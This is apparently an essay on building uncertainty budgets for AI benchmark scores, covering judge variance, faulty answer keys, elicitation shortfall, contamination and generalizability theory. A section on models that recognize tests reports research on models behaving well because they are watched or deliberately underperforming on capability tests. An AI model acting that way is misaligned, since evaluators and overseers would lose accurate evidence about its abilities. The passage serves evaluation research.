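Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, found that judges contributed less variance than the answers did. The Microsoft benchmark tests chat products on questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For the 120 expert-level questions, they collected three sets of answers from each of three products and graded every set three times. In each grading, three language models voted on whether the answers contained each of 5,414 claims. The score's standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers and 0.15 to 0.18 between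 gradings of the same set. Shaik and colleagues concluded that money is better spent on collecting more answers than on grading again.

The studies disagree because Zhu and colleagues changed the judge, while Shaik and colleagues used the same panel every time. If that panel is too strict by three points, all nine results for a product are three points too low and the standard deviation is unaffected. The Office study therefore measured inconsistency and could not detect a constant bias. The judges on its panel appear to differ in strictness, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than the other two, and any two judges matched the full panel's verdict on only 78 to 89 per cent of the claims. The differences may still be smaller than on MT-Bench, because checking whether an answer contains a claim depends less on taste than rating a conversation from 1 to 10.

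If an evaluator defines the measurand as the score from a particular panel, the grading uncertainty only needs to include the variation between gradings. A claim about correctness must also account for any bias the whole panel shares, which neither study measured. Zhu and colleagues treat the panel's average as the right answer, so their method cannot detect a shared bias. An evaluator also cannot assume that a judge has the same bias on different benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of mental health support.

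In the invented example, the evaluator used one judge and measured its errors against the experts' labels, so the budget needs no further entry for the choice of judge. A different judge would have its own Se and Sp, but should give about the same p after correction.

### Audits of answer keys

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49 per cent of MMLU's questions contain errors. The estimate comes from MMLU-Redux, a set of 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which 14 experts checked. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions were faulty. The answer key was wrong for 33 per cent, and most of the other faulty questions were unclear or had more than one right answer. Ten leading models scored between 55 and 60 per cent on all the virology questions but between 86 and 93 per cent on the sound ones.

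Harder benchmarks seem to have more errors, perhaps because few people can check the answers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be at the limit of what models could do. Only 668 passed without changes. The team revised 1,143, some only in the explanation of the answer, and could not settle the other 689. Models scored about 8 to 11 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer.

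Some of that gain may come from how the team found the errors. It used models' answers to help flag suspicious questions, so it was more likely to notice a wrong key when models answered correctly than when they made the same mistake as the key. The models also scored higher on the corrected questions than on the benchmark as a whole, which fits this explanation.

An error rate can describe a whole benchmark only if the auditors checked every item or a random sample. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity questions for which at least half of the models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. The key was wrong for 23.8 per cent of these questions and right for 65.4 per cent. Because the questions were selected this way, 23.8 per cent is not an error rate for the benchmarks. Agreement among models is also weak evidence against a key, since the key was right for most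 of these questions.

A statistical method developed for school exams can make better use of the models' answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items in seven benchmarks. They described the chance that a model with ability θ matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models, c is roughly the chance of matching by guessing, and d is the value that P approaches for very strong models. For a sound item d should be close to 1, however difficult the item is. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones do, so the key is probably wrong.

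Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 per cent were mislabelled. The reference labels for this test came from GPT-5.4, which based them on the outputs of several strong models, so the test would miss mistakes that all of them share. Land and Bikel also found that benchmark builders had copied errors from older datasets into newer ones. Two benchmarks with a common source can therefore be wrong in the same way, like the ten resistors calibrated against one standard.

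### Wrong keys near saturation

Let w be the share of items with a wrong key, p the model's true accuracy and r the chance that the model gives the answer in a wrong key. If the model is equally accurate on both groups of items, the expected score is

score = (1 − w)p + w·r

For open-ended questions r is usually close to zero, so even a perfect model can score only 1 − w. If w is 5 per cent, a model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent scores 66.5, and one with 98 per cent scores 93.1. Wrong keys cause about a tenth of the first model's recorded failures and 71 per cent of the second's. Near the maximum score, a model can gain points mainly by matching wrong answers in the key, so a higher score may no longer indicate a better model.

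Programming benchmarks have the same problem when their tests reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The true limit is less certain, because some correct solutions may happen to match what the tests expect. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

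Wrong labels often change scores more than they change rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to check the labels of 598 images sampled from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. Both judges called the label wrong for 23.2 per cent of the sample. Correcting those labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5 to 53.0 per cent, but the ranking of 103 models changed little (rank correlation 0.90). About a third of the top five models' errors were on images with questioned labels.

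Wrong keys need their own entry in the budget if the experts relied on the key to label outputs. In the invented example, the experts judged each output without looking at the key. When the judge marked a correct answer as incorrect because the key was wrong, they recorded a mistake by the judge, so Se already includes the effect. If they had relied on the key, the evaluator would need a separate audit of randomly chosen items. Even if an audit of 60 items found no wrong keys, an error rate of up to about 5 per cent would still be plausible.

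## Systematic errors that repetition does not reveal

If the evaluator in the invented example ran the same 400 items again with the same prompt and scaffold, the new score would probably be within two points of 70 per cent. That agreement would be no evidence against errors that shift every run in the same direction. The model would fail hard items in every run if it ran out of computing budget on them, or pass items in every run if its training data had included the answers. A model may also behave differently whenever it recognizes a test.

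### Corrections and one-sided limits

JCGM (2008) expects evaluators to look for systematic effects and correct for every significant one, as the laboratory did for buoyancy.

When nobody has measured an effect, it may still be possible to say how large it could be. One of JCGM's examples is titration, in which a chemist adds a reagent to a solution until a signal shows that the reaction is complete. The chemist always adds slightly too much, never too little. If the excess is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an upper limit L, then

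best estimate of the excess = L/2

standard uncertainty = L/√12 ≈ 0.29 L

The chemist subtracts L/2 from the measured amount and enters 0.29 L in the budget as a Type B component. Without the correction, the root-mean-square error would be L/√3, twice as large. If small excesses are more likely than large ones, the chemist can use half of a normal distribution instead. Its expected value is 0.80σ and its standard uncertainty is 0.60σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the full normal distribution.

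The same calculation works for any effect that can only raise or only lower a benchmark score, as long as the evaluator has grounds for choosing L.

### Too little elicitation

Measurand C is the best performance that elicitation could reach. For this measurand, the evaluator has to add g, the gain from a better set-up, which cannot be negative.

Evaluators can estimate part of g from a curve of score against inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use on each item. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such curves, measured at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. The study used one simple scaffold and ten attempts per task. The models could use far more tokens than usual, summarize their earlier work when it became too long, and submit up to 999 answers.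 In half the attempts, the scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain in percentage points from the typical published budget (the upper end, if it is a range) to the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens per attempt | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
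| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

The size of the gain depends on the evaluator's starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's research on inference budgets, reports a gain of about 25 per cent for the two programming benchmarks because it starts from one million tokens. An evaluator who wants to use such a curve has to measure the gain from their own budget.

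Some of these gains also come from a change of measurand. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even when the model could not identify it. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Measurand C is an average pass rate for single answers, so the example's evaluator should expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

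A curve that is still rising at the largest budget gives only a lower limit for C. To judge this, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope over the last doubling of the budget,

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

which is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a slope below 1 as a plateau. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still above this at ten million tokens, while on HealthBench all six levelled off within the usual budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget and no plateau appeared.

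If the score has not plateaued, the evaluator has to include a token budget in the definition of C. Suppose the score rises by 4 points per tenfold increase in tokens and the test used one million tokens per item. If C allows 100 million, g is about 8 points, provided the trend continues. Even when the score plateaus, the model may be capable of a higher one, because it may have run into a time limit or needed different tools. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that they expected others to improve on.

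The shortfall also differs between models, so it does not cancel when evaluators compare them. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the strongest models it tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, and the trend in this length over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. An upper limit for g based on older models may therefore be too low for a new one.

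Evidence also comes from retesting the same model with a better scaffold or after further training for the task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified of 33 per cent with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the research organization METR found that elicitation made much more difference than model version on some agent tasks. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others, and it treats its results as lower limits. A record of such later gains is a reasonable basis for a Type B evaluation. But people are more likely to publish a large gain than a failed attempt, and the gap between little and much elicitation overstates the shortfall for an evaluator who has already put some effort into elicitation.

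The evaluator can also search for a better set-up directly. In its best-practice document of July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation as a series of experiments. Before using the tuning items, the evaluator tries ideas by hand on two to five other items and reads the outputs. The evaluator records the reason for every change and its effect on the results, even for settings they later discard. The network also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large difference may mean that the model is running in a degraded form.

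Tuning and scoring on the same items would cause an error in the opposite direction. If an evaluator runs 20 equally good prompts once each on the same 400 items, chance variation between runs gives each score a standard deviation of 1.4 points in the example. The highest of the 20 scores would on average be about 2.7 points above that prompt's true accuracy on those items. Scoring the chosen prompt on a fresh set of items removes this bias.

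The record of discarded settings also provides evidence about g. If the first ten settings raised the tuning score by 6 points and the next 30 did not raise it further, more search of the same kind will probably gain little. The record is weaker evidence about untried kinds of scaffold. JCGM calls the uncertainty of the method perhaps the most difficult component to evaluate, because other methods, "some of them as yet unknown", might give systematically different results.

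### The elicitation entry in the example

The evaluator in the example used one prompt and one scaffold and did not search for better ones. They limit C to ten times the tokens used in the test and exclude further training of the model. From published curves and earlier gains on similar items, they judge that the shortfall is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 points. With L = 10,

correction = 10/2 = +5 points

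standard uncertainty = 10/√12 = 2.9 points

Correcting for the grader's error rates had already raised the score from 70 to 70.6 per cent, and adding 5 points for the shortfall brings the estimate of C to 75.6 per cent. If the evaluator had kept the estimate at 70.6 and described the shortfall as "±10 points", the interval would have included values below the accuracy of the tested set-up, which are impossible for C.

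For this entry alone, k = 2 gives a range of −0.8 to 10.8 points, which extends past the limits of 0 and 10. JCGM warns that this can happen when a uniformly distributed component dominates the total. For a uniform distribution, k = 1.65 is enough to cover 95 per cent of the values.

The upper limit of 10 points is debatable. Two of the five average gains in the table are larger, although they include the benefit of repeated submissions. If the limit were 20 points, the correction would be +10 points and the standard uncertainty 5.8 points. The shape of the distribution matters less. If the probability fell steadily from its highest value at 0 to zero at 10, the correction would be +3.3 points and the standard uncertainty 2.4 points.

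### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close variants of them. It raises the score above the model's accuracy on new items. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that OpenAI reported finding parts of several standard benchmarks accidentally included in GPT-4's training data.

If the evaluator knows roughly how many items could have leaked, simple arithmetic limits the effect. Suppose at most a share c of the items leaked, the model passes all of those, and they are otherwise as difficult as the rest. With an observed score s, the accuracy on new items is at least

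(s − c) / (1 − c)

For a score of 70 per cent and a share of 10 per cent, this is 66.7 per cent. The correction therefore lies between −3.3 points and 0. Treating all values in this range as equally likely gives a correction of −1.7 points with a standard uncertainty of 1.0 point.

A better method is to write new items that match the old ones. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of a question with its accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer and the same reasoning. The new versions may happen to be harder, easier or less natural, so the observed gap is the sum of two effects:

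gap = inflation from the public wording + difference in difficulty

The uncertainty of the correction has to include the second term, which the evaluator can estimate only by assumption or from models known to be clean. The audit also misses some contamination, because a model that has learned the answer as well as the wording may pass both versions. *CleanScore* therefore treats a gap of zero as good evidence against inflation from the wording but much weaker evidence against contamination overall.

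Even without these problems, an audit needs many items. Suppose a model passes 74 of 100 public items and 70 of their new counterparts, and the results differ on 14 of the pairs. The gap of 4 points has a standard uncertainty of 3.7 points. Reducing that uncertainty to 1 point would take about 1,400 pairs.

Unpublished items allow a similar comparison. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has a public and a private part. The estimated abilities of 47 model configurations were nearly the same on both, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public part. This is good evidence that no single model had an unfair advantage, but weaker evidence that the scores are free of inflation. If item difficulty is estimated from the same models' answers, as is usual with such ability scales, inflation shared by all models makes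 the public items look easier without changing any model's estimated ability.

Contamination may usually inflate different models' scores by similar amounts. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original items with paraphrases for 47 publicly released models and found this pattern, with contamination rarely changing the ranking. The study also included 74 models trained under known conditions, some on the original test items, some on paraphrases and some only on the legitimate training data. If the finding holds more widely, a comparison between two models needs a much smaller correction for contamination than either model's score does.

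Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tried to detect contamination without new test items. They define contamination sensitivity as how strongly a model's performance responds to cues related to the test items, and score confidence as how far the score can be trusted as evidence of general ability. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passes on a question as completely as it can, and a second copy answers without seeing the original. In the noisy conditions, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and another copy answers from their combined output. The researchers argue that a model should not score higher in the noisy conditions than in the clean one unless the fragments cue recall of its training material.

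In a test of 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions, five models beat their clean score with one noisy copy, and ten did with eight copies. The largest gain was 26 points. With nine copies, 180 answers changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong, an average gain of about 5 points per model.

Song and colleagues count any gain above zero as a violation. But when a quarter of the answers change, as they did with nine copies, the gain for one model has a standard uncertainty of about 5 points, so a model with no real gain would exceed its clean score almost half the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall rise, but nine damaged versions may together contain more of the question than any one of them, and the single copy in the clean condition may have left something out. A gain of 26 points over a supposedly complete version makes such an omission a serious possibility.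 The experiment used one public benchmark, so it cannot separate these explanations from contamination. Running the same procedure on unpublished questions would help to separate them. For now, a large gain justifies commissioning parallel items but does not justify subtracting the gain from the score.

In the invented example, the writers finished the 400 items after the model's training ended and kept them private. The evaluator therefore sets the correction for leaked items to zero and judges its uncertainty negligible.

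### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may perform differently than in ordinary use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the error can go in either direction. In tests of how a model tends to behave, it may behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of ability, a model could score too low by holding back, which AISI has found models can sometimes do when instructed to.

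*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them. Repeating the official test would have produced the same low readings, with a small standard deviation. The comparison only partly fits because Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed the software to do this, whereas a model may come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

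To estimate the size of this effect, an evaluator would have to compare test results with the model's performance on similar work outside tests. Such data are rare, and few are reliably graded. The evaluator can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but that count does not show how many percentage points the effect adds to or takes from the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this as an open research problem. It recommends reporting any explicit mentions alongside the results.

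Test recognition can also undermine the evidence for other corrections. If a model holds back throughout a test, its score may level off as the budget grows, and an evaluator could mistake that plateau for the limit of its ability.

### Is an unmeasured bound honest?

The evaluator in the example did not measure the range of 0 to 10 points for the elicitation shortfall. One objection is that the figure of 2.9 points is therefore a guess stated too precisely. Beside the 1.9 points calculated from 2,000 marks, it looks equally well founded, yet a different guess about the upper limit could move the estimate of C by 5 points. JCGM's text gives this objection some support. JCGM says that a Type B evaluation usually rests on comparatively reliable information, asks for quantitative data wherever possible, and advises collecting more data when a component based only on limits contributes much to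 the total.

Leaving the elicitation entry out of a budget for C is also a guess. It sets both the correction and its uncertainty to zero, which amounts to claiming that the first set-up the evaluator tried was the best possible. Few people who have tuned a scaffold would believe that. JCGM warns that omitting a meaningful source of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions, and its method explicitly allows probabilities that express a degree of belief.

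The reply is more convincing, but only if the evaluator shows where the range comes from. The entry should have its own line, with the limits, the assumed distribution and the evidence for both, so that a reader who prefers 20 points can recalculate the result. Rounding the uncertainty to 3 points in the final statement would also avoid suggesting more precision than the judgement has. An evaluator who cannot defend any upper limit can instead follow METR and report the result as a lower limit for C, although this is less useful to a regulator who needs to know how much more a determined user could achieve.

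Both sides assume that an evaluator can at least bound the effect, and that depends on the evidence available. With enough parallel items, an evaluator can measure how much a public wording inflates the score and enter a correction. The evaluator can also measure and correct for the gain from a larger budget or a scaffold that they have tried. For set-ups that nobody has tried, the evaluator can only state a bound, and the one-sided Type B entry is meant for this case.

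Evaluators often have neither a measurement of the effect of test recognition nor a useful bound on it. A pass rate must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, but a budget entry that wide would make every result meaningless, and a narrower one would have no basis. In the example, the evaluator leaves test recognition out of the calculation and states next to the result the assumption that the model behaved in the test as it would elsewhere.

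## Combining the components into a budget

The evaluator in the invented example now has a figure for nearly every source of uncertainty. These figures come from the 2,000 marks, a check by experts, other people's studies of prompts and scaffolds, and a judgement about elicitation. An evaluator with enough resources may instead run one experiment that varies several settings together, which can estimate many components at once and also shows how the settings affect one another.

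### One pilot for many components

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, provides the method for combining the components. It treats a score as one of many that the researcher would have accepted as equally good. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a test as a sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions. A score is dependable only to the extent that it generalizes from that sample to the universe. Each kind of condition that could have been different, such as the prompt or the judge, is called a facet.

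The pilot is usually crossed, which means that every item goes with every prompt and every judge, with several runs of each combination. The marks then follow the model

mark = μ + item + prompt + judge + item×prompt + item×judge + prompt×judge + residual

Here μ is the overall average, and each of the other terms is a deviation from it with its own variance. The judge term is a judge's overall strictness. The item×judge interaction term is a judge's tendency to mark a particular item more or less strictly than usual. If two judges both pass 70 per cent of the outputs but disagree about which ones, they differ only in this term. The residual contains the variation between runs and any more complicated interactions.

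The model is mixed if it has both random and fixed terms. For a random term, the prompts or judges in the pilot represent a larger population, and the analyst estimates the variance of that population. For a fixed term, the claim covers only the settings the evaluator chose, and the analyst estimates the effect of each setting.

Estimating a variance means subtracting the part of the observed spread that chance would produce. Suppose a pilot uses 30 items, three prompts and five runs, and the prompts average 72, 69 and 66 per cent. The variance of these averages is 9 squared points. Every prompt used the same items, so differences in difficulty cancel, but the item×prompt interaction and the variation between runs do not. If the variances of these two effects are 0.01 and 0.082, they add 0.01/30 + 0.082/150 to the variance of each average, or about 8.8 squared points. That leaves 0.2 for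 the prompts themselves, so the six-point range is almost entirely due to chance. Mixed-model software does the same kind of subtraction for all the components together.

In a design study, the evaluator then projects the variance of a planned evaluation with n items, V prompts, K judges and R runs of each combination:

u² = σ²_item/n + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/K + σ²_item×prompt/(nV) + σ²_item×judge/(nK) + σ²_prompt×judge/(VK) + σ²_residual/(nVKR)

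Each denominator is the number of separate draws of that effect in the average. The formula therefore shows which kinds of additional sampling are worthwhile. Adding items, for example, reduces four of the seven terms but does not change the other three.

Messing suggests a pilot with 30 items, two prompts and three runs (180 calls, for less than a dollar) to find the largest component, and at least three prompts and five runs for usable estimates. In a test on political texts, a $16 pilot ranked the components in the same order as a $75 experiment with 13 times as many calls. Its projected variance was within 6 per cent of the full result for one scoring method and about 25 per cent below it for the other. But the pilot data were a subset of the full data, so agreement with a fresh experiment would probably be worse.

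### The Total Evaluation Error framework

Messing's Total Evaluation Error framework combines design studies with a mixed model that includes interactions. One application is to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Messing took 36 of its requests, three from each of 12 hazard categories, and collected responses from four models. Dropping three refusals left 141 pairs of request and response, which serve as the items. Three language models judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

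In the latest version of the paper, the choice of judge accounts for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score, and the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7 per cent. The similar figure in the April 2026 version, 43.9 per cent, is the item-by-judge interaction's share of the variance of single verdicts.

The two results are compatible. Averaging over 141 items divides the variance of the interaction by 141 but does not reduce the variance from a judge's overall strictness. If strictness accounted for just 0.8 per cent of the variance of single verdicts, it would contribute 2.6 times as much as the interaction to the variance of the average, as it does in the latest version. Zhu and colleagues found the same reversal on MT-Bench, where questions were the largest source of variance in single ratings but judges dominated the variance of a model's average. A share of variance therefore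 can't be interpreted without knowing whether it refers to single ratings or to the final score.

The distinction also affects the advice on adding items. The April version treats the three judges as fixed, which excludes their strictness from the projected variance, and predicts that doubling the items would reduce that variance by 38.7 per cent. If the choice of judge counts as a source of uncertainty and contributes 43.8 per cent of the total variance, doubling the items can reduce the total by at most 28 per cent.

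Repeating the same calls reduces the uncertainty very little. According to the April version, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard uncertainty by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the uncertainty by only another 3 per cent.

Messing's results for MMLU depend heavily on which prompts were in the pilot. The April version used 200 questions, five prompts, three temperatures, three models and eight runs. Differences between items, including differences in which items each model found hard, made up 70 per cent of the variance in single marks. Variation between runs made up 20 per cent, the item-by-prompt interaction 8 per cent, and shifts in a model's average from one prompt to another 2 per cent. Putting these variances into the formula for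 a single model gives the following projections.

| Design | Calls | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one prompt, one run | 200 | 6.0 points |
| 200 items, one prompt, five runs | 1,000 | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 items, one prompt, one run | 1,000 | 5.5 points |
| 200 items, five prompts, one run each | 1,000 | 3.3 points |

In the first design, prompts account for only 2 per cent of the variance of single marks but about 80 per cent of the variance of the average. The usual formula, which considers only the spread between items, would give an uncertainty of 2.7 points instead of 6.0. In Messing's simulation, spreading the same evaluation budget over several prompts roughly halved the error, although the April version calls prompt sensitivity on MMLU negligible because it contributes little to the variance of single marks.

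The latest version uses a stricter choice of prompts and reaches a different result. Items are now the largest source of variance in the average, and prompts contribute only 2.7 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when the prompt that left out the answer format is included. The five prompts in the April analysis probably included that prompt. An evaluator who kept it in the pilot would spend money on more prompts, while one who excluded it would spend it on more items. The design study's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't determine which prompts belong to the population.

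According to the April version, naive standard errors, which ignore the choice of prompt and judge, were 43 per cent too small for the safety test and 41 per cent too small for a test that rated political texts from 1 to 5, so the correct intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide. Naive 95 per cent intervals contained the average over all the settings 80 per cent of the time in the safety test and 49 per cent of the time in the political text test. Messing's wider intervals contained it 93 per cent of the time in both tests.

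Messing lists several limits of the analysis. It measures variation, so it misses any bias that all the judges share, and it cannot show whether the items cover the subject. It also treats the tested model and the judge separately and leaves out interactions between them, such as a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. A language model wrote the alternative prompts, which are probably more alike than prompts written by different people, so the prompt variance is a lower bound. All the tests were in English.

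The percentages also depend on whether the analysis uses probabilities or log-odds. About 94 per cent of the safety verdicts were "safe". When Messing switched to log-odds, the item-by-judge component's share of the variance in single verdicts rose from 44 to 87 per cent. The ranking of the main components stayed the same, but the percentages do not apply to a benchmark with a different pass rate.

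### Levels and rankings

The formula for u² applies to claims about the level of a score, such as the claim that a model exceeds 80 per cent. In a ranking, a strict judge who marks every model down equally does not affect the order. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' writing, therefore distinguishes two kinds of error variance. Absolute error variance includes everything that shifts scores up or down, while relative error variance includes only what changes their order.

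Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the relative version to benchmarks with language model judges. The systems under test are the object of measurement, the thing that the scores should tell apart. With s for system, i for item and j for judge, the relative error variance is

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n + σ_sj²/K + σ_sij²/(nK) + σ_e²/(nKR)

and the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_δ²)

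G is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between systems, and researchers conventionally want it to be at least 0.8. The second term of σ_δ² comes from judges who favour particular systems and does not depend on n, so with a single judge G cannot exceed σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²), however many items the benchmark has.

Anand estimated these limits from 350,000 judgements of 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration. For MT-Bench questions scored from 0 to 5, the limit was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798, and on the three other sets of questions it was above 0.8. The algebra implies that a limit exists, but its value depends on which judges the analyst includes.

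Changing the scoring method made a larger difference than adding judges. When the judges compared two answers directly instead of rating each one, the limit rose to 0.986. However, in direct comparisons a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can cancel this bias by presenting each pair in both orders.

Leaderboards allow a similar analysis on a much larger scale, though of a different kind of variation. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for models with downloadable weights. They divided the variance of scores on six benchmarks among four facets and their interactions.

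| Source | Share of score variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor (who submitted the model) | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment (type of tuning) | 1.9% |
| Interactions between these | 27.3% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The benchmark share mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't affect a ranking within one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues attribute the contributor share to differences in data, computing and training methods, so it isn't measurement error in the usual sense. They call it noise only for someone who wants to know what the architecture explains. The estimates for the more complicated interactions are weak because most contributors used only a few of the possible combinations of architecture and tuning. The order of the four main shares stayed the same in several checks.

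This study cannot replace a pilot like Messing's. Each model has only one score per benchmark, so the residual combines variation between runs with everything else the four facets don't explain. The leaderboard data also include no experiment with different prompts or judges. Hardy and colleagues show where differences between published scores come from, but an uncertainty budget requires an estimate of how much one model's score would change under another acceptable test.

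They also re-ranked the models by an estimated general ability, after adjusting for contributor, size and tuning. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent, although about 90 per cent stayed in the top tenth. Some of that change comes from replacing the average score with a different measurand, so the change overstates how unreliable the original ranking was as a ranking by average score.

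### The completed budget

The evaluator in the example did not run a crossed pilot, so the budget combines lines from separate sources. All figures except the sensitivity coefficients are in percentage points. A is accuracy on similar items and prompts with the tested scaffold, B is the same accuracy across comparable scaffolds, and C is the best performance elicitation could reach.

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Contribution to C |
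|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of items and runs | Type A | 1.90 | 1.18 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Grader's sensitivity | Type A | 1.54 | −0.83 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Grader's specificity | Type A | 3.00 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Choice of prompt | Type B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Choice of scaffold | Type B | 3.5 | 1 | – | 3.5 | – |
| Elicitation shortfall | Type B | 2.9 | 1 | – | – | 2.9 |
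| Computing environment, leaked items | Type B | negligible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | | | | 3.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Expanded uncertainty, k = 2 | | | | 6.3 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The results in per cent, at k = 2, are

A = 70.6 ± 6.3

B = 70.6 ± 9.4

C = 75.6 ± 8.6

Sampling of items and runs alone would give an error bar of ± 3.8 points around the uncorrected 70 per cent. The full uncertainty for B is two and a half times as large. The same marks also support the narrower claim that accuracy on exactly these 400 items, with the tested prompt and scaffold, is 70.6 ± 3.6 per cent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the grader's error rates.

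The prompt line has a sensitivity coefficient of 1 because the evaluator took the 1.5 points from published differences in accuracy. If that figure had come from the spread of this judge's pass rates, the evaluator would have had to multiply it by 1.18, as in the sampling line, because those rates differ by less than the true accuracies do.

C omits the scaffold line because C refers to the best scaffold, not a typical one. The 3.5 points in that line describe how far one scaffold's score may lie above or below the average of comparable scaffolds. For C, switching to the best scaffold can only raise the score, and the elicitation shortfall's range of 0 to 10 points already includes that gain. Adding the scaffold line would count the effect twice and allow for a loss that the definition of C excludes.

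The gain g in the measurement model for C covers prompts as well as scaffolds. The evaluator based its range of 0 to 10 points on gains that other people achieved from simple scaffolds like the tested one, but with their own prompts. The range therefore describes the shortfall from a typical prompt. The tested prompt may be better or worse than typical, so the budget includes a prompt line, which adds 1.5 points to the uncertainty of g. If the range had referred to the tested prompt itself, the budget would not need this line and the expanded uncertainty of C would be 8.0 points.

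The budget also shows where further work would help. For A, sampling contributes half of the variance and the choice of prompt almost a quarter. Doubling the number of items would reduce the expanded uncertainty from 6.3 to 5.5 points. Using a different prompt for each of the five runs would reduce it to 5.7 without extra runs. For B, doubling the items would reduce it only from 9.4 to 8.9, while averaging over four scaffolds would reduce it to 7.2.

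Recognition of the test has no line, so all three results assume that the model behaved in the test as it would elsewhere.

### Double counting and correlation

A budget that lists many sources can easily count the same variation twice. For example, the 1.90 points for sampling already include the variation between runs and the judge's inconsistency, so a separate line for either would count it again. If the evaluator had used a different prompt for each run, the 1.90 points would also have included part of the prompt effect, and adding the full 1.5 points for that effect would have been too much.

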